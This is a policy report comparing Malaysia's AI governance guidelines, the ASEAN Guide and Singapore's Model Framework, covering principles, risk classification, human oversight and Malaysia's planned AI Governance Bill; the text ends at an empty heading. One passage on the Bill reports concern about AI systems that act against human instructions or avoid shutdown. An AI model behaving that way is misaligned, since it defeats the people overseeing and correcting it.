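# Malaysia's AI governance guidelines, the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, and Singapore's framework

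## The documents and the bodies behind them

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (ASEAN Guide) and Malaysia's National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE) give non-binding advice on how to build and use artificial intelligence responsibly. The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional organisation that includes Malaysia, endorsed the ASEAN Guide in February 2024. Malaysia's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) published the AIGE seven months later. Singapore had published the first edition of its Model AI Governance Framework (Model Framework) in 2019. How closely these texts agree matters to companies that work in several Southeast Asian countries and to the Malaysian government, which is now drafting a binding law on AI.

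### ASEAN and its digital ministers

ASEAN was founded on 8 August 1967 and has its secretariat in Jakarta. It had ten members when its ministers took up the guide. Timor-Leste has since joined, and the January 2026 reprint of the ASEAN charter lists eleven members (ASEAN, 2007).

ASEAN makes decisions by consultation and consensus under Article 20 of its *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), so in practice a text passes only when no government blocks it. If governments cannot agree, the ASEAN Summit, the meeting of heads of state or government, may choose another way to decide. Members also promise to stay out of one another's internal affairs. ASEAN has no equivalent of the European Union's power to make a law that applies directly to companies in every member state.

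Below the Summit, ministers meet by subject. Digital ministers meet in the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN), which until late 2019 was a meeting of telecommunications and information technology ministers. Science ministers meet separately. These bodies carry out the Summit's decisions, strengthen cooperation in their fields and send reports and recommendations to the bodies above them. The charter gives them no power to legislate.

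ADGMIN endorsed the ASEAN Guide at its fourth meeting, in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024. In their joint statement, the ministers called it a "practical and implementable tool" for the trusted use of AI in the region (ASEAN, 2024). The endorsement was a joint public approval, not a treaty, and required no ratification. The charter took effect only after all ten members had ratified it, and it obliges them to pass any domestic laws needed to comply. The ASEAN Guide places no such duty on governments or companies. It describes adoption as voluntary, states that it does not replace any existing or upcoming law, and encourages national authorities to consult it when they write their own policies. Malaysia was therefore free to copy the guide, adapt it or write something quite different.

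The ministers gave the ASEAN guide little legal force. *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, from the US-ASEAN Business Council, which speaks for American companies in the region, attributes this light touch to differences in member states' digital readiness and institutional capacity. At a conference the ASEAN Secretariat held in June 2024, representatives of Indonesia's communications ministry and of MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government body for digital policy, gave another reason, saying that governments were still learning about AI and had few staff who understood it. The two explanations are compatible because a rule that binds everyone needs the consent of the least prepared government, and in 2024 even the better prepared ones were not sure what they wanted to require.

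The country that hosts ADGMIN need not be the country that chairs ASEAN. The ASEAN chair rotates every calendar year in the alphabetical order of the members' English names. The chair runs the Summit and the main councils, but under Article 31 it chairs the meetings of subject ministers only "where appropriate". Laos was chair in 2024, and ASEAN (2024) names its prime minister, Sonexay Siphandone, as chair in the notice of the October summits in Vientiane. But Singapore's minister for communications and information, Josephine Teo, chaired ADGMIN that February, with Thailand's digital minister as vice-chair. The ministers agreed to meet next in Thailand in January 2025, the year Malaysia was due to chair ASEAN. Malaysia's chairmanship is therefore not enough reason to credit it with what ADGMIN approved in 2025.

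### Who does what in Malaysia

MOSTI wrote Malaysia's guidelines, but another ministry now leads on AI policy. MOSTI launched the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (AI Roadmap) in August 2022, before Malaysia had a separate digital ministry. One of the plan's action items was to produce national guidelines on AI governance and ethics. In *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*, the deputy prime minister credits the work to MOSTI, a working committee of the National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee, Universiti Teknologi Malaysia and partners from industry and civil society.

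The Ministry of Digital is much younger. Its first anniversary was on 12 December 2024, according to Twentytwo13's *PM launches National AI Office*, so it was about seven weeks old when ADGMIN endorsed the ASEAN Guide.

Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof launched the AIGE in Putrajaya on 20 September 2024, with both ministers attending. According to The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players*, the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, told reporters that the guidelines were a reference for industry, not a legal requirement. Chang considered existing laws adequate for the moment but hoped that parts of the AIGE would eventually become law. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that the guidelines were in line with ASEAN's own initiative and would help Malaysia as ASEAN chair in 2025. His remark shows that the government wanted people to read the AIGE alongside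 ASEAN's work, but it is weak evidence of how closely the two texts match.

By then the Cabinet had approved a new AI office under the Ministry of Digital. The approval came on 28 August 2024 (National AI Office, 2024), three weeks before the AIGE came out, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim opened the office on 12 December. The arrangement was temporary, with MyDIGITAL guiding the office through its first year.

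Anwar launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a limited company, on 28 July 2026. AI Malaysia's *FAQ* and GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* both describe it as the permanent successor to the National AI Office, and the *FAQ* calls it the national lead agency for AI under the Ministry of Digital. Its six functions include AI strategy and policy and "AI governance, trust and assurance", so the subject matter of the AIGE now falls within its remit. AI Malaysia also houses a new AI Safety Institute, which Gobind told parliament in November 2026 would research, test and assess AI risks (Xinhua, *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official*, 2026). The Ministry of Digital itself is drafting the AI Governance Bill, which Gobind expects to reach Parliament by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest (The Star, *AI Governance Bill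 expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027*, 2026).

One ministry wrote the AIGE, and a different ministry will decide how much of it becomes law.

### The documents in order of date

| Document | Date | Publisher | Intended readers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Framework | 2019; second edition 21 January 2020 | Infocomm Media Development Authority, Singapore (second edition) | Organisations that deploy AI, mainly private companies | Voluntary guidance |
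| AI Roadmap | August 2022 | MOSTI | Government bodies and the industries they want to adopt AI | Policy plan for 2021-2025 |
| ASEAN Guide | 2 February 2024 | ASEAN | Organisations that design, develop or deploy AI; some chapters for governments | Voluntary guidance |
| AIGE | 20 September 2024 | MOSTI | End users; policymakers; developers and suppliers | Voluntary guidance |

Unlike the other three documents, the AI Roadmap is a government plan for bringing AI into the Malaysian economy. MOSTI launched it more than a year and a half into the period it covers. It is included here because the AIGE grew out of it and the AIGE's seven principles first appeared in it.

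The ASEAN Guide also began with a plan, ASEAN's digital masterplan for the years to 2025, which called for a regional policy giving best-practice guidance on AI governance and ethics. The guide lists the second edition of Singapore's Model Framework among its examples of what governments had already published. It runs to about 85 pages. Roughly the first 60 contain the advice, and the rest contain a template for assessing the risks of an AI system and a set of case studies. The guide covers commercial uses and non-military or dual-use ones. Most of it is written for organisations that build or deploy AI systems, and two chapters give recommendations for governments.

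At about 135 pages, the AIGE is about 50% longer, and MOSTI addressed it to a wider public. Its central section has one part for each group of readers: about ten pages for end users (workers, consumers and society in general), about 25 for policymakers, and over 30 for developers, designers, technology providers and suppliers. MOSTI also intended the AIGE as a starting point for sectors such as healthcare and finance to develop their own guidelines.

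The AIGE remains in official use, at least as a reference. AI Malaysia's *Governance* page lists it with the ASEAN Guide among guidelines "currently being used" to develop and deploy AI in Malaysia, though the list does not show how many companies follow it. In July 2026 the government also issued a voluntary AI Code of Ethics, meant to help organisations apply the AIGE's seven principles to actual systems. AI Malaysia's *Practical Guide* also explains those principles for public and private bodies, so the agency is evidently still building on the AIGE.

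### Terms that the comparison relies on

The 2024 ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics covers only "traditional AI", a term missing from its list of definitions. Judging from the rest of the text, the term means roughly software that sorts, scores, predicts or recommends. The guide defines AI as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its examples include software that screens job applications, estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan or gives farmers advice on their crops.

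Generative AI produces new content. According to MOSTI, developers train a model on large datasets, and the model uses the patterns it learns to generate text, images, video, music or software code. The AIGE gives ChatGPT as its example. The two categories overlap, since a company can also use a language model to screen job applications.

Neither document fully covered generative AI. MOSTI explained the technology in the AIGE but left policy on it, including intellectual property, to the next version. ASEAN listed some risks, such as deepfakes and false answers, and recommended that governments adapt the guide to deal with them. That work led to a 2025 addition, the Expanded Guide on generative AI. A Malaysian company launching a chatbot in late 2024 could find general principles in both documents but little advice specific to chatbots.

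An organisation can ignore voluntary guidance without legal penalty, but it must still comply with existing law. A company that handles personal data in Malaysia, for example, must comply with the Personal Data Protection Act whichever AI guide it follows. According to the ASEAN Secretariat, most ASEAN governments had taken this voluntary approach to AI by mid-2024, usually with one set of guidance for all sectors.

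In AI governance, interoperability is the degree to which a company's work to follow one country's AI rules also satisfies another's. ASEAN named it as one of the two main purposes of its guide, along with alignment within the region. A lender might use software to score loan applicants in both Kuala Lumpur and Singapore. If the authorities in both places recommend the same checks on risk, bias and human oversight, the lender can do the work once and keep one set of records. If the recommendations differ, it has to do some of the work twice or decide which advice to leave aside. As long as all the advice is voluntary, a mismatch means lost time and perhaps some lost credibility with customers. The consequences could be more serious once Malaysia has a binding law.

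## How far Malaysia's guidelines follow the ASEAN Guide

At the launch, Gobind said that the AIGE was in line with ASEAN's work, and its content mostly is. The two documents make much the same recommendations to AI companies, and a company can follow both at once. But MOSTI had settled its principles before the ASEAN Guide existed, and it wrote a good part of the AIGE for readers whom the ASEAN Guide barely addresses.

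### What the AIGE takes from the ASEAN Guide

The searchable text of MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* mentions the ASEAN Guide only in Section 2.5, a short history of international work on AI ethics. Two bullet points there record that ASEAN's members approved the guide in February 2024 and describe it as practical help for organisations that want to develop and deploy AI. The description closely follows ASEAN's own summary but omits the word "traditional", so readers would not learn from it that ASEAN had left generative AI mostly for later.

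Section 4 of the AIGE was the natural place for a proper comparison with the ASEAN Guide, but it leaves the guide out. Its table sets out the principles, readers and special features of seven documents, which come from the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries), UNESCO, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Commission, Japan and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body. The ASEAN Guide is also missing from the list of references. Timing may explain part of the omission. A chart in the AIGE still gives March 2024 as the expected launch date, so MOSTI had probably drafted most of the text before ADGMIN endorsed the guide in February. But the published version mentions a cybersecurity law that the government gazetted on 26 June, so MOSTI was still revising the text four months after the endorsement and could have added the guide.

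MOSTI very probably took one passage from the ASEAN Guide or a draft of it, without giving a source. In Section B3.5, on managing risk, MOSTI writes that "AI systems are different from legacy technologies and may pose unfamiliar risks", then calls for robust risk management at every stage of the "model lifecycle" to encourage "greater use of AI technologies in the region". The ASEAN Guide has the same opening sentence, the same call (with "AI system" in place of "model") and the same ending. The phrase "in the region" is natural in a document for ten countries but odd in advice to Malaysian policymakers.

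The definitions of the principles also share wording. ASEAN asks companies to ensure "proper access control and protection of critical or sensitive systems". The AIGE has "proper access, control and protection of critical situations", which makes little sense. The garbled version looks like the copy, but it is harder to establish here which text came first, because MOSTI's principles are older than the ASEAN Guide and both texts may have drawn on a common source.

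### The two lists of principles

Malaysia's seven principles date from its AI Roadmap of August 2022, about 18 months before the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting endorsed the ASEAN Guide's seven, so they cannot derive from the Guide. The table lists the principles in Malaysia's order.

| AIGE | Closest match in the ASEAN Guide | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness and equity | MOSTI names religion as a possible ground of bias; ASEAN puts more weight on regular testing |
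| Reliability, safety and control | Robustness and reliability; the safety half of "Security and safety" | MOSTI combines reliability with safety and adds human control |
| Privacy and security | Privacy and data governance; the security half of "Security and safety" | MOSTI puts security with privacy; ASEAN puts it with safety |
| Inclusiveness | No separate principle; partly under fairness and human-centricity | Only MOSTI lists it separately |
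| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Little; both cover disclosure and explanation |
| Accountability | Accountability and integrity | MOSTI names developers, owners and other "AI actors"; ASEAN mainly names the companies that deploy AI |
| Pursuit of human benefit and happiness | Human-centricity | MOSTI discusses human oversight here; ASEAN discusses manipulative design and effects on jobs |

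Most of these differences would affect how a company organizes its records more than what it does. For example, a hospital that protects a diagnostic system from hackers needs the same encryption and access controls whether it lists them under privacy or safety.

Inclusiveness is a partial exception. MOSTI asks for inclusive development methods, tools that suit vulnerable groups, and diversity among AI developers and decision-makers. The ASEAN Guide partly overlaps with this, asking for representative training data, special attention to vulnerable people, and tests with users from varied backgrounds. It also describes a representative ethics board as valuable, but it does not ask companies to diversify their development teams, so a company that had followed only the ASEAN Guide would have to review its hiring to meet MOSTI's guidelines.

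The two lists of principles are similar partly because they draw on the same sources. MOSTI describes its principles as consistent with those of UNESCO, the OECD and the European Commission. ASEAN consulted UNESCO's and the Commission's texts while drafting and cites the OECD's as an example. MOSTI and ASEAN could easily have arrived at similar lists without either copying the other.

Comparing the lists is harder than it looks in the table, because the AIGE has no single definition of each principle. Section 2.7 explains all seven, and the parts for end users, policymakers and developers each explain them again. In Section 2.7, transparency covers the technical workings of an AI system and the human decisions around it, and MOSTI lists five things to provide, including information about training data and a way to challenge decisions. For end users, transparency is mostly about what a company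 does with their personal data. Some of the variation is deliberate, because MOSTI expects each group to interpret the principles for its own circumstances and promises operational definitions later. Other inconsistencies come from poor editing, such as transparency being the seventh principle in one passage and the fifth elsewhere, and a checklist for policymakers having identical entries under reliability and privacy.

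Pages 25 and 26 of the AIGE contain what appear to be reviewers' comments, which MOSTI printed as though they were part of the guidelines. One says that the meaning of the principles varies "from section to section" and suggests a single explanation of each, perhaps modelled on UNESCO's. Another begins "We would appreciate the clarification". The comments also say that business software suppliers "like Salesforce" may not know how customers use their tools, and so should have duties that match their limited control. Salesforce is named in the acknowledgements. The complaint about definitions was correct, and it matters more now than it did in 2024, because a law needs terms with one settled meaning.

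### What Malaysia added

The ASEAN Guide mainly advises companies on how to treat their users. Malaysia's AIGE also addresses users directly, with a list of dos and don'ts (protect your personal data, do not rely solely on AI) and a statement of consumer rights. It says consumers must have the right to an explanation, to have personal data deleted, to deal with a human instead of an AI system and to go to court as a group. The ASEAN Guide suggests only that companies consider an opt-out where feasible, and it calls human review "reasonable" where a fully automated decision may have a significant impact. A bank that let rejected borrowers ask for human review would satisfy the ASEAN Guide, but under the AIGE those borrowers should have been able to deal with a person from the start. The AIGE therefore asks for more, but it is voluntary and cannot create legal rights, so a consumer who wants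 to enforce any of these rights must rely on another law.

The AIGE also draws on national and religious principles, which a regional text could hardly do. MOSTI connects its AI principles to the Federal Constitution and to the Rukun Negara, five national principles that Malaysia proclaimed in 1970 to help rebuild harmony between its communities. MOSTI pairs belief in God with fairness, which in practice means that AI should not discriminate by religion. It pairs courtesy and morality with privacy and human dignity, and loyalty to king and country with transparency, though this last link is less obvious. If any of the seven AI principles conflicts with the Constitution, the Constitution prevails.

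Another page gives an Islamic perspective, in which humans are stewards (*khalifah*) of what God has provided, so they must keep authority over AI and use it for the public good. MOSTI considers the seven principles consistent with Islamic teaching and does not propose a separate religious test for AI products.

None of this conflicts with the ASEAN Guide, which tells companies to obey national laws and constitutions and to take account of local values. MOSTI's guidelines specify those laws and values for Malaysia. The clearest practical effect is on bias testing. The ASEAN Guide's examples of bias usually involve gender, race or ethnicity, so a lender that had tested its software only for those would need to add religion in Malaysia.

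Both documents go slightly beyond their stated scope on generative AI. MOSTI left generative AI policy to the next version of its guidelines but still made eight suggestions for consumer protection, including immediate disclosure of AI-generated content, accuracy standards and liability for harmful output. One of its case studies is a school chatbot that uses language models. The ASEAN Guide is about traditional AI, but it also describes how Singapore's government approves its own products built on large language models.

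### ASEAN's recommendations to governments

The ASEAN Guide's advice for governments provides another way to check Gobind's statement. It recommends training workers, supporting AI start-ups and the industry around them, investing in research, promoting tools that help companies govern AI, and informing citizens about AI's effects.

Malaysia's record in the AIGE is strongest on public awareness and data. An online course, AI untuk Rakyat ("AI for the people"), teaches students, professionals and older people what AI is and includes material on responsible use. ASEAN advises governments to open selected data to businesses, and Malaysia's statistics department publishes official data in machine-readable form on its OpenDOSM site. To support research, ASEAN suggests sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out new technology. MOSTI runs one, and WISE AI, a Malaysian company that verifies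 customers' identities online, has been through it.

Malaysia was weaker on skills and funding. MOSTI reported a shortage of AI professionals, poor infrastructure in parts of the country and costs that smaller companies struggle to meet. The ASEAN Guide suggests grants for start-ups and subsidised courses, but the AIGE announces no grant scheme. MOSTI also promoted tools only weakly, listing software for checking bias, privacy and reliability but noting that it did not officially endorse any of it.

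Malaysia was therefore doing much of what ASEAN recommended, but this is weak evidence that ASEAN influenced it. Malaysia had been promoting AI in the economy under its AI Roadmap since 2022, and the recommendations are so broad that most governments with an AI plan would meet several of them.

### The argument over voluntary guidance

The AIGE itself contains some of the strongest criticism of voluntary rules. MOSTI argues that without regulation the market might prefer the cheapest AI to the most ethical. It blames a lack of regulation for a steep rise in misuse, though it gives no figures, and accepts that existing laws often fall short when AI is involved. In the part for developers, an imaginary contractor asks how to practise responsible AI when the client's contract does not require it. MOSTI advises the contractor to educate the client, negotiate better terms and set a good example.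 The advice is sensible, but a contractor who competes on price has a reason to ignore it.

The AIGE's case studies have a similar weakness. Under fairness, WISE AI reports "no bias" in its data collection and model development, and Anhsin Technology, which makes the school chatbot, offers nearly the same assurance. WISE AI does cite an American government evaluation of its face recognition, but the AIGE gives no error rates by ethnic group or sex for either company. ASEAN asks companies to test for bias regularly and correct what they find, but readers of the AIGE can't tell whether either company did so.

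There are also good reasons for light regulation. A ministry can revise guidelines faster than parliament can amend a statute, and MOSTI planned regular updates. Small companies may not be able to afford every safeguard, and ASEAN concedes that a central AI governance board may be too much for them. A law can also easily place a duty on a supplier that cannot carry it out, as the comment about Salesforce suggests.

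Chang said at the launch that existing law was adequate for the moment. This view has some merit, because data protection and consumer law already bind companies that use AI. MOSTI's list of about 20 relevant statutes does little to support it, however, since the list includes the Adoption Act 1952, which deals with the adoption of children.

Voluntary guidance was a reasonable first step when officials were still learning what to require. It works best where a company already wants its customers' trust, and does least for people such as job applicants and borrowers, who are harmed when a system fails but have no say in the company's contract to buy it. MOSTI did not expect the AIGE to be enough on its own either, and wrote that statutes would provide enforceable rules and guidelines would continue to complement them.

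### The AI Governance Bill

The Ministry of Digital has not yet brought the AI Governance Bill to Parliament, so these details come from official statements and may change. The law would cover AI systems, their lifecycle, and the people and companies that develop or deploy them, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). In The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026), the minister describes it as a preventive layer on top of existing laws. Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026) reported in June that the law would also make people or organisations answerable for harm or risk from AI.

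High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). The ministry said companies that make chatbots or applications for children would have to design them for safety, assess their risks regularly and filter out harmful content (The Star, *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry*, 2026). These duties would presumably apply to products like the school chatbot in the AIGE.

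Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reported in October 2026 that Gobind also wants the law to deal with AI systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down. The tone was markedly different in 2024, when MOSTI warned readers not to "invent imaginary dangers" and questioned predictions that machines would turn hostile, although it advised developers to include an emergency shut-off.

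The Bill would create a system for reporting AI incidents. Gobind told Parliament in November that the government would use the reports to find patterns of risk and improve safeguards, Xinhua reported. The system would work through existing channels, with the Health Ministry covering mental health and the Women, Family and Community Development Ministry covering social protection. The government is also working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk uses, which may include AI companions that children could come to depend on emotionally. The ASEAN Guide asks companies to document and correct errors but does not set up a channel for reporting them to a government.

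The new AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. According to Xinhua, it is to conduct testing and research and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for different sectors. In the AIGE, MOSTI had proposed a feasibility study for an advisory agency, independent of commercial and political interests, that could monitor compliance and intervene to protect the public. The institute may become good at testing AI, but it lacks that independence because it is part of AI Malaysia, which is under the Ministry of Digital.

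In September 2026 Gobind still thought the Bill might reach Parliament that quarter, The Star reported. By October he expected to table it early in 2027, which leaves little time before his own deadline.

A binding law would depart from the ASEAN Guide's voluntary approach without breaching the guide, which expressly defers to existing and upcoming national laws. The duties that Gobind has announced on testing and human oversight would make parts of the guide's advice compulsory. The law and the guide are more likely to conflict over which systems count as high-risk. The ASEAN Guide lets companies judge risk by the severity and probability of harm, while MOSTI reproduced the European Union's categories in the AIGE. If the Bill follows the European categories, a system that a company rates as medium-risk under the ASEAN Guide could be high-risk under Malaysian law.

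## Comparison with Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework

ASEAN took its method of judging risk and most of its advice to companies from Singapore. A company that has worked through the second edition of Singapore's Model Framework (2020) has therefore done nearly everything the ASEAN Guide recommends. It could reuse much of that work under the AIGE, but it would have to reclassify its AI systems because MOSTI took its risk categories from the European Union.

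### Singapore's four-part procedure

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) was published by the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's privacy regulator, a role that the law assigns to the Infocomm Media Development Authority. It is a manual for organisations that deploy AI at scale, and it does not cover companies that only update their office software to a version that includes AI. The framework turns two broad ideas into a four-part procedure, without adding new ethical principles. The ideas are that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should serve people's interests.

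Singapore's framework starts with internal governance, under which a company decides who is responsible for each stage of an AI project, trains those people and makes sure managers know how its systems are performing. It can use existing committees. Mastercard, one of PDPC's examples, scores each proposed project for risk and sends only high-risk projects to a council that includes its chief data, privacy and information security officers.

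The company then decides how much human involvement each system needs by weighing what it hopes to gain against the harm a wrong decision could do. Grab, a ride-hailing company, allocates over 5,000 trips a minute. No one could check every match, and a poor one rarely hurts anybody, so Grab lets the software decide alone and reviews its overall performance.

Operations management, the third and longest part, covers data and models. PDPC asks companies to record where their data came from, look for bias in it, and keep separate data for training and testing. They should also test the model on different demographic groups where relevant. The hiring-software company pymetrics does this with a rule from American employment practice. If its model selects 50 of 100 male applicants, it must select at least 40 of 100 equally qualified women. PDPC treats explainability, robustness and regular tuning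 as close to essential, but suggests reserving expensive measures, such as having an outside team reproduce the results, for the features that affect people most.

The last part of the framework covers communication with the people affected. Companies should disclose that they use AI and explain decisions in terms that customers can act on, for instance by telling a rejected borrower that they would have been approved with 15% less debt. Companies can keep the workings of a fraud detector secret, since criminals would use the information. If a fully automated decision matters to a customer, PDPC considers it reasonable to offer a human review. The ASEAN Guide's similar advice comes from this recommendation.

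### What ASEAN borrowed and what it added

The main chapter of the ASEAN Guide has the same four parts as Singapore's framework, in the same order and with almost the same headings. Many sentences match too. PDPC described the second part as a method "to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite", and ASEAN kept the phrase, including the incorrect "its". Both documents use the example of the borrower with the 15% debt problem, and both warn that a stock-picking program could make markets more volatile if too many investors followed it.

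The ASEAN Guide acknowledges only some of what it takes from Singapore's Model Framework. It credits Annex A, its risk assessment template, to a self-assessment guide that accompanies the Model Framework. PDPC developed that guide with the World Economic Forum to help organisations find gaps in how they govern AI. The main chapter of the ASEAN Guide has no such credit, so readers unfamiliar with the Model Framework would not know how much of the text comes from Singapore.

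Annex A has 39 questions, with suggested practices beside most of them and a space for the company's answer. Four are about the system's purpose, and the rest follow the four parts of the procedure, with 23 on operations. One question is whether the company will test the system on different demographic groups, and another is how staff would take control of a safety-critical system. A company that had already completed Singapore's self-assessment could presumably reuse many of its answers.

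The ASEAN Guide also adds material of its own. It gives developers and deployers separate duties, and suggests that companies buying AI use their contracts to get the information they need from the supplier. It describes more kinds of bias than the Model Framework does and asks companies to estimate how much energy their systems use. PDPC left the effects of AI on employment out of its framework. The ASEAN Guide asks companies to redesign jobs so that AI adds to workers' skills, though it refers readers to a Singaporean guide on the subject.

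Two of the six case studies come from Singapore's government. One is about the Smart Nation Group, which oversees government products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A team can experiment internally without permission, but it needs approval from a central working group before outside users test the product, and again before full release. The Smart Nation Group considers products for the public riskier than internal ones, and products that retrieve facts riskier than those that help with language. The other is about Ministry of Education software that adapts lessons to individual pupils. Teachers wanted more say over what their pupils saw, so the ministry planned to let them add their own materials.

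Some companies had used Singapore's procedure before ASEAN adopted it. Computer Weekly reported that the Singaporean bank DBS applied the framework to software for detecting money laundering. The bank considered the likelihood and severity of possible harm, then let the model make decisions under human supervision. Such examples show that a large bank can follow the procedure, but they are weaker evidence that it reduces harm, because most of the accounts came from the companies using it.

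### The process in Malaysia's guidelines

MOSTI organised its process around the life cycle of an AI system. A company begins with data governance, which means collecting representative data, labelling it accurately and protecting personal information. It then chooses a model, trains it, checks it on separate data and puts it into use. Users should learn what the system can and cannot do and have a way to report problems. The company monitors the system in real time, watches for bias and for changes in the incoming data, and tests every update before release. It also builds an emergency shut-off in case the system behaves unexpectedly.

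The next steps after the shut-off are a performance index, which tracks measures such as fairness and explainability, and a full risk analysis. The company uses the results to improve the system, keeps records of the whole process and reports to users, regulators and the public.

Most of this has a counterpart in Singapore's procedure, but the order differs. ASEAN asks companies to assess risks before they collect any data, while MOSTI puts the full risk analysis near the end. MOSTI probably did not intend companies to wait, since it also calls for risk management at every stage. But a team that followed the steps literally could release a model before working out whom it might harm.

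The shut-off goes further than the Model Framework, which recommends human takeover or safe shutdown only for safety-critical systems. The performance index is harder to use. MOSTI's sample measures include demographic parity, which compares how often different groups get a favourable result, but also an aviation safety index and Gross National Happiness. A bank or hospital would have to design most of its own index.

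### Grids and tiers

PDPC judges risk with a two-by-two grid, rating both the severity and the probability of the harm a decision could cause as high or low. In its worked example, an online shop recommends food to its customers. A bad recommendation does little damage because customers can ignore it, so the shop needs no human involvement, however common bad recommendations are. PDPC sets no numerical thresholds. It says companies may also consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether a human could realistically intervene.

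The ASEAN Guide keeps Singapore's grid of severity and probability of harm but adds three risk levels that do not fit it. Minimal risk means low severity and low probability, and high risk means high severity "and/or" high probability. Those two definitions cover all four boxes, leaving none for medium risk. Read literally, they would make an online shop's product recommendations high-risk if bad ones were common, although the Guide itself gives product recommendations as an example of AI that can run without human approval. The levels make sense only if companies also allow for medium severity and medium probability, so two companies could easily rate the same product differently.

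MOSTI reproduced the categories of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which depend mainly on what a system is for:

| Tier in the AIGE | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; manipulation of vulnerable groups; real-time remote identification of people by their faces |
| High | AI in products where safety matters; biometrics; critical infrastructure; border control |
| Minimal and low | Spam filters; computer games; AI-generated images, if users know what they are |

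A company using a grid assesses its own product and has an interest in a low score. Tiers are more predictable, but a careful developer and a careless one end up in the same tier if their products do the same job. Tiers also need precise definitions, but MOSTI's summary lists biometrics as high-risk and then includes AI that can recognise faces among everyday low-risk uses.

The grid is also more immediately useful to a company, which can use a system's position on it to help decide how closely people should supervise the system. In Europe, a system's risk tier brings legal duties, but the AIGE is voluntary and attaches few specific instructions to each tier. It says that high-risk products "should be highly regulated", which is advice for the government rather than for Malaysian companies.

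### Human oversight

The AIGE also classifies human oversight differently from the other two documents. The ASEAN Guide uses Singapore's categories, while the AIGE uses human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, the same three as the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. MOSTI very probably took the categories from those guidelines, since the AIGE summarises them and adapts an assessment list from the expert group that wrote them.

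| Singapore and ASEAN | European Commission, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop: the AI advises and a person makes each decision | Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle |
| Human-over-the-loop: a person supervises and can take control | Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation |
| Human-out-of-the-loop: the AI acts alone, with no human override | Human-in-command: people oversee the system's overall activity and effects, and decide when and how to use it |

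The terms in the first two rows are close in meaning, and PDPC gives "human-on-the-loop" as another name for its supervisory category. A company could wrongly treat the terms in the third row as equivalent. Out-of-the-loop describes how the system makes individual decisions, while in-command describes control over the system as a whole, so both can be true at once. Nobody at Grab approves each trip, but its managers can still change the software or stop using it. A company with a Singaporean assessment could therefore keep its description of who approves what, but would need to add who has the authority to withdraw the system.

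A human in the loop does not always provide much protection. The ASEAN Guide warns of automation bias, in which people get so used to a system being right that they approve its answers without checking. Singapore's Model Framework asks that the person receive enough information to make a proper decision, but the ASEAN Guide is more direct about the risk that the person will not use that information.

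### One identity check, three documents

WISE AI's identity check reads a new customer's identity card, looks for signs of identity fraud, checks that a live person is in front of the camera and recognises the face. MOSTI's case study gives a false acceptance rate below 5% as an example of good practice, meaning the system would accept fewer than 50 of every 1,000 impostor attempts. The case study does not give the share of genuine customers whom the system turns away.

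Suppose a bank with branches in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur wants to use this software.

| Matter | Model Framework | ASEAN Guide | AIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Severity and probability of harm | The same, plus a level of risk | European tier |
| Human role | In, over or out of the loop | The same | In the loop, on the loop or in command |
| Data and testing | Origin and quality of data; tests by demographic group | The same, plus information from the supplier | Similar, plus a performance index |
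| Customers | Disclosure; a way to contest important decisions | The same | Also the option of dealing with a human |
| Failure | Human takeover if safety-critical | Incident response plan | Emergency shut-off |

Under the Model Framework, the bank would start by considering what could go wrong. An impostor could open an account in somebody else's name and use it for fraud, which is serious for the victim. A genuine customer who fails the check suffers less, provided there is another way to open an account. The bank might reasonably choose human supervision, with the software approving clear matches and staff examining doubtful ones. Some of those 50 impostors would still look like clear matches, so the bank would also need later safeguards, such as watching new accounts for unusual payments.

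The bank would also need to know whose faces the software learned from. PDPC gives a very similar case as an example of bias: a system trained only on Asian faces may not work well for a population that includes other people. WISE AI designed its product for the range of faces in Southeast Asia, which suits most customers in Malaysia, but the bank should ask for separate results for customers from elsewhere. ASEAN also uses face recognition as an example, noting that a company may be unable to tell whether a supplier's product is suitable if it cannot find out which groups the training data covered.

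The bank could reuse most of this evidence. The data records, error rates by group, security tests and supplier's answers would serve all three documents, and the assessment on Singapore's grid would carry over to the ASEAN Guide with little change. The bank would have to add a shut-off procedure for the AIGE, along with a way for customers to deal with a person, perhaps at a branch.

The risk rating would not carry over, and the AIGE gives no clear answer because it treats biometrics as high-risk but everyday face recognition as low-risk, and the software is both. The EU Act is more precise. Its high-risk category for remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, which is the main purpose of an identity check. Malaysia's planned law will need similar detail if banks are to know which duties apply.

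### Testing tools and later frameworks

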